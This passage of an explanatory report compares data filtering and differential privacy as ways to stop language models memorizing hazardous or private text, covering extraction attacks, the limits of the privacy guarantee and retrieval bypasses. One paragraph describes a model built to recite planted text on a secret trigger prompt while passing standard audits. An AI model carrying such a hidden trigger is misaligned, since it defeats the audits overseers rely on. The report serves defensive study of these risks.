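| VaultGemma 1B | not reached | not reached | not reached |

With both clipping and noise, Noor and colleagues recovered nothing from any of the four models, even at 50 copies. The guarantee provides almost no protection at that number of copies, since the limit would be e²⁵⁰. Clipping alone helped two of the models but was not a reliable substitute for using both. The failure to recover text applies only to the attacks tried, and the recitations that Diwan and colleagues obtained show that a model can leak text once the guarantee is too weak to protect it.

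A differential privacy guarantee can also allow a leak even when the training data contains only one copy of the text. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that the protection depends on how easily an attacker could have guessed the secret anyway. By their formula, with ε = 2 and δ = 0, keeping the chance of a correct single guess below 1% requires at least 739 equally likely possibilities. A long passage easily meets this condition, but a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a certain illness, has only two possibilities. An attacker would be right half the time by guessing, and the guarantee would allow that to rise to 93%. Differential privacy can therefore protect a distinctive sentence much better than the simple fact it states.

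Measurements can also fail if the developer is dishonest. Che and colleagues built a system that recited a planted text word for word in response to one secret prompt, but they found nothing when they ran standard audits on it. Those audits mostly examine the probabilities a model gives to the text in its normal context, which the secret prompt bypassed.

### What neither method covers

The two methods offer different kinds of assurance.

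| | *Deep Ignorance* | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Assurance** | Low scores and resistance in the tests the researchers ran | A proved limit on the effect of one sequence |
| **Data covered** | Documents the filter removed | Every 1,024-token sequence, with weaker protection for each extra copy |
| **Main cost** | Harmless documents lost, with little effect on general ability | Ability comparable to models about five years older |

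Missed documents are mainly a problem for filtering, because the model trains on them as usual. Even a small amount of missed text can matter; Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Differential privacy applies to every document, but it counts two differently worded pages separately even when they contain the same secret.

Neither method stops a model from learning a fact from other sources. A filtered model might work out something hazardous from permitted biology, and a privately trained one might learn where a person works from a dozen pages that each mention it. This is less of a problem for memorized text, because a model can usually get the exact wording only from the passage itself or from someone quoting it.

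Both methods act on the weights, so they cannot control text that a model receives while running, such as web search results. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well even though they had no prior knowledge of the material. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstracts, so the researchers combined it with filtering. None of their defences worked when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

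O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to give a model such a search tool could usually search for the information themselves. A company could also use this gap deliberately by keeping sensitive material out of the weights and in a separate database that only trusted users' models can search.
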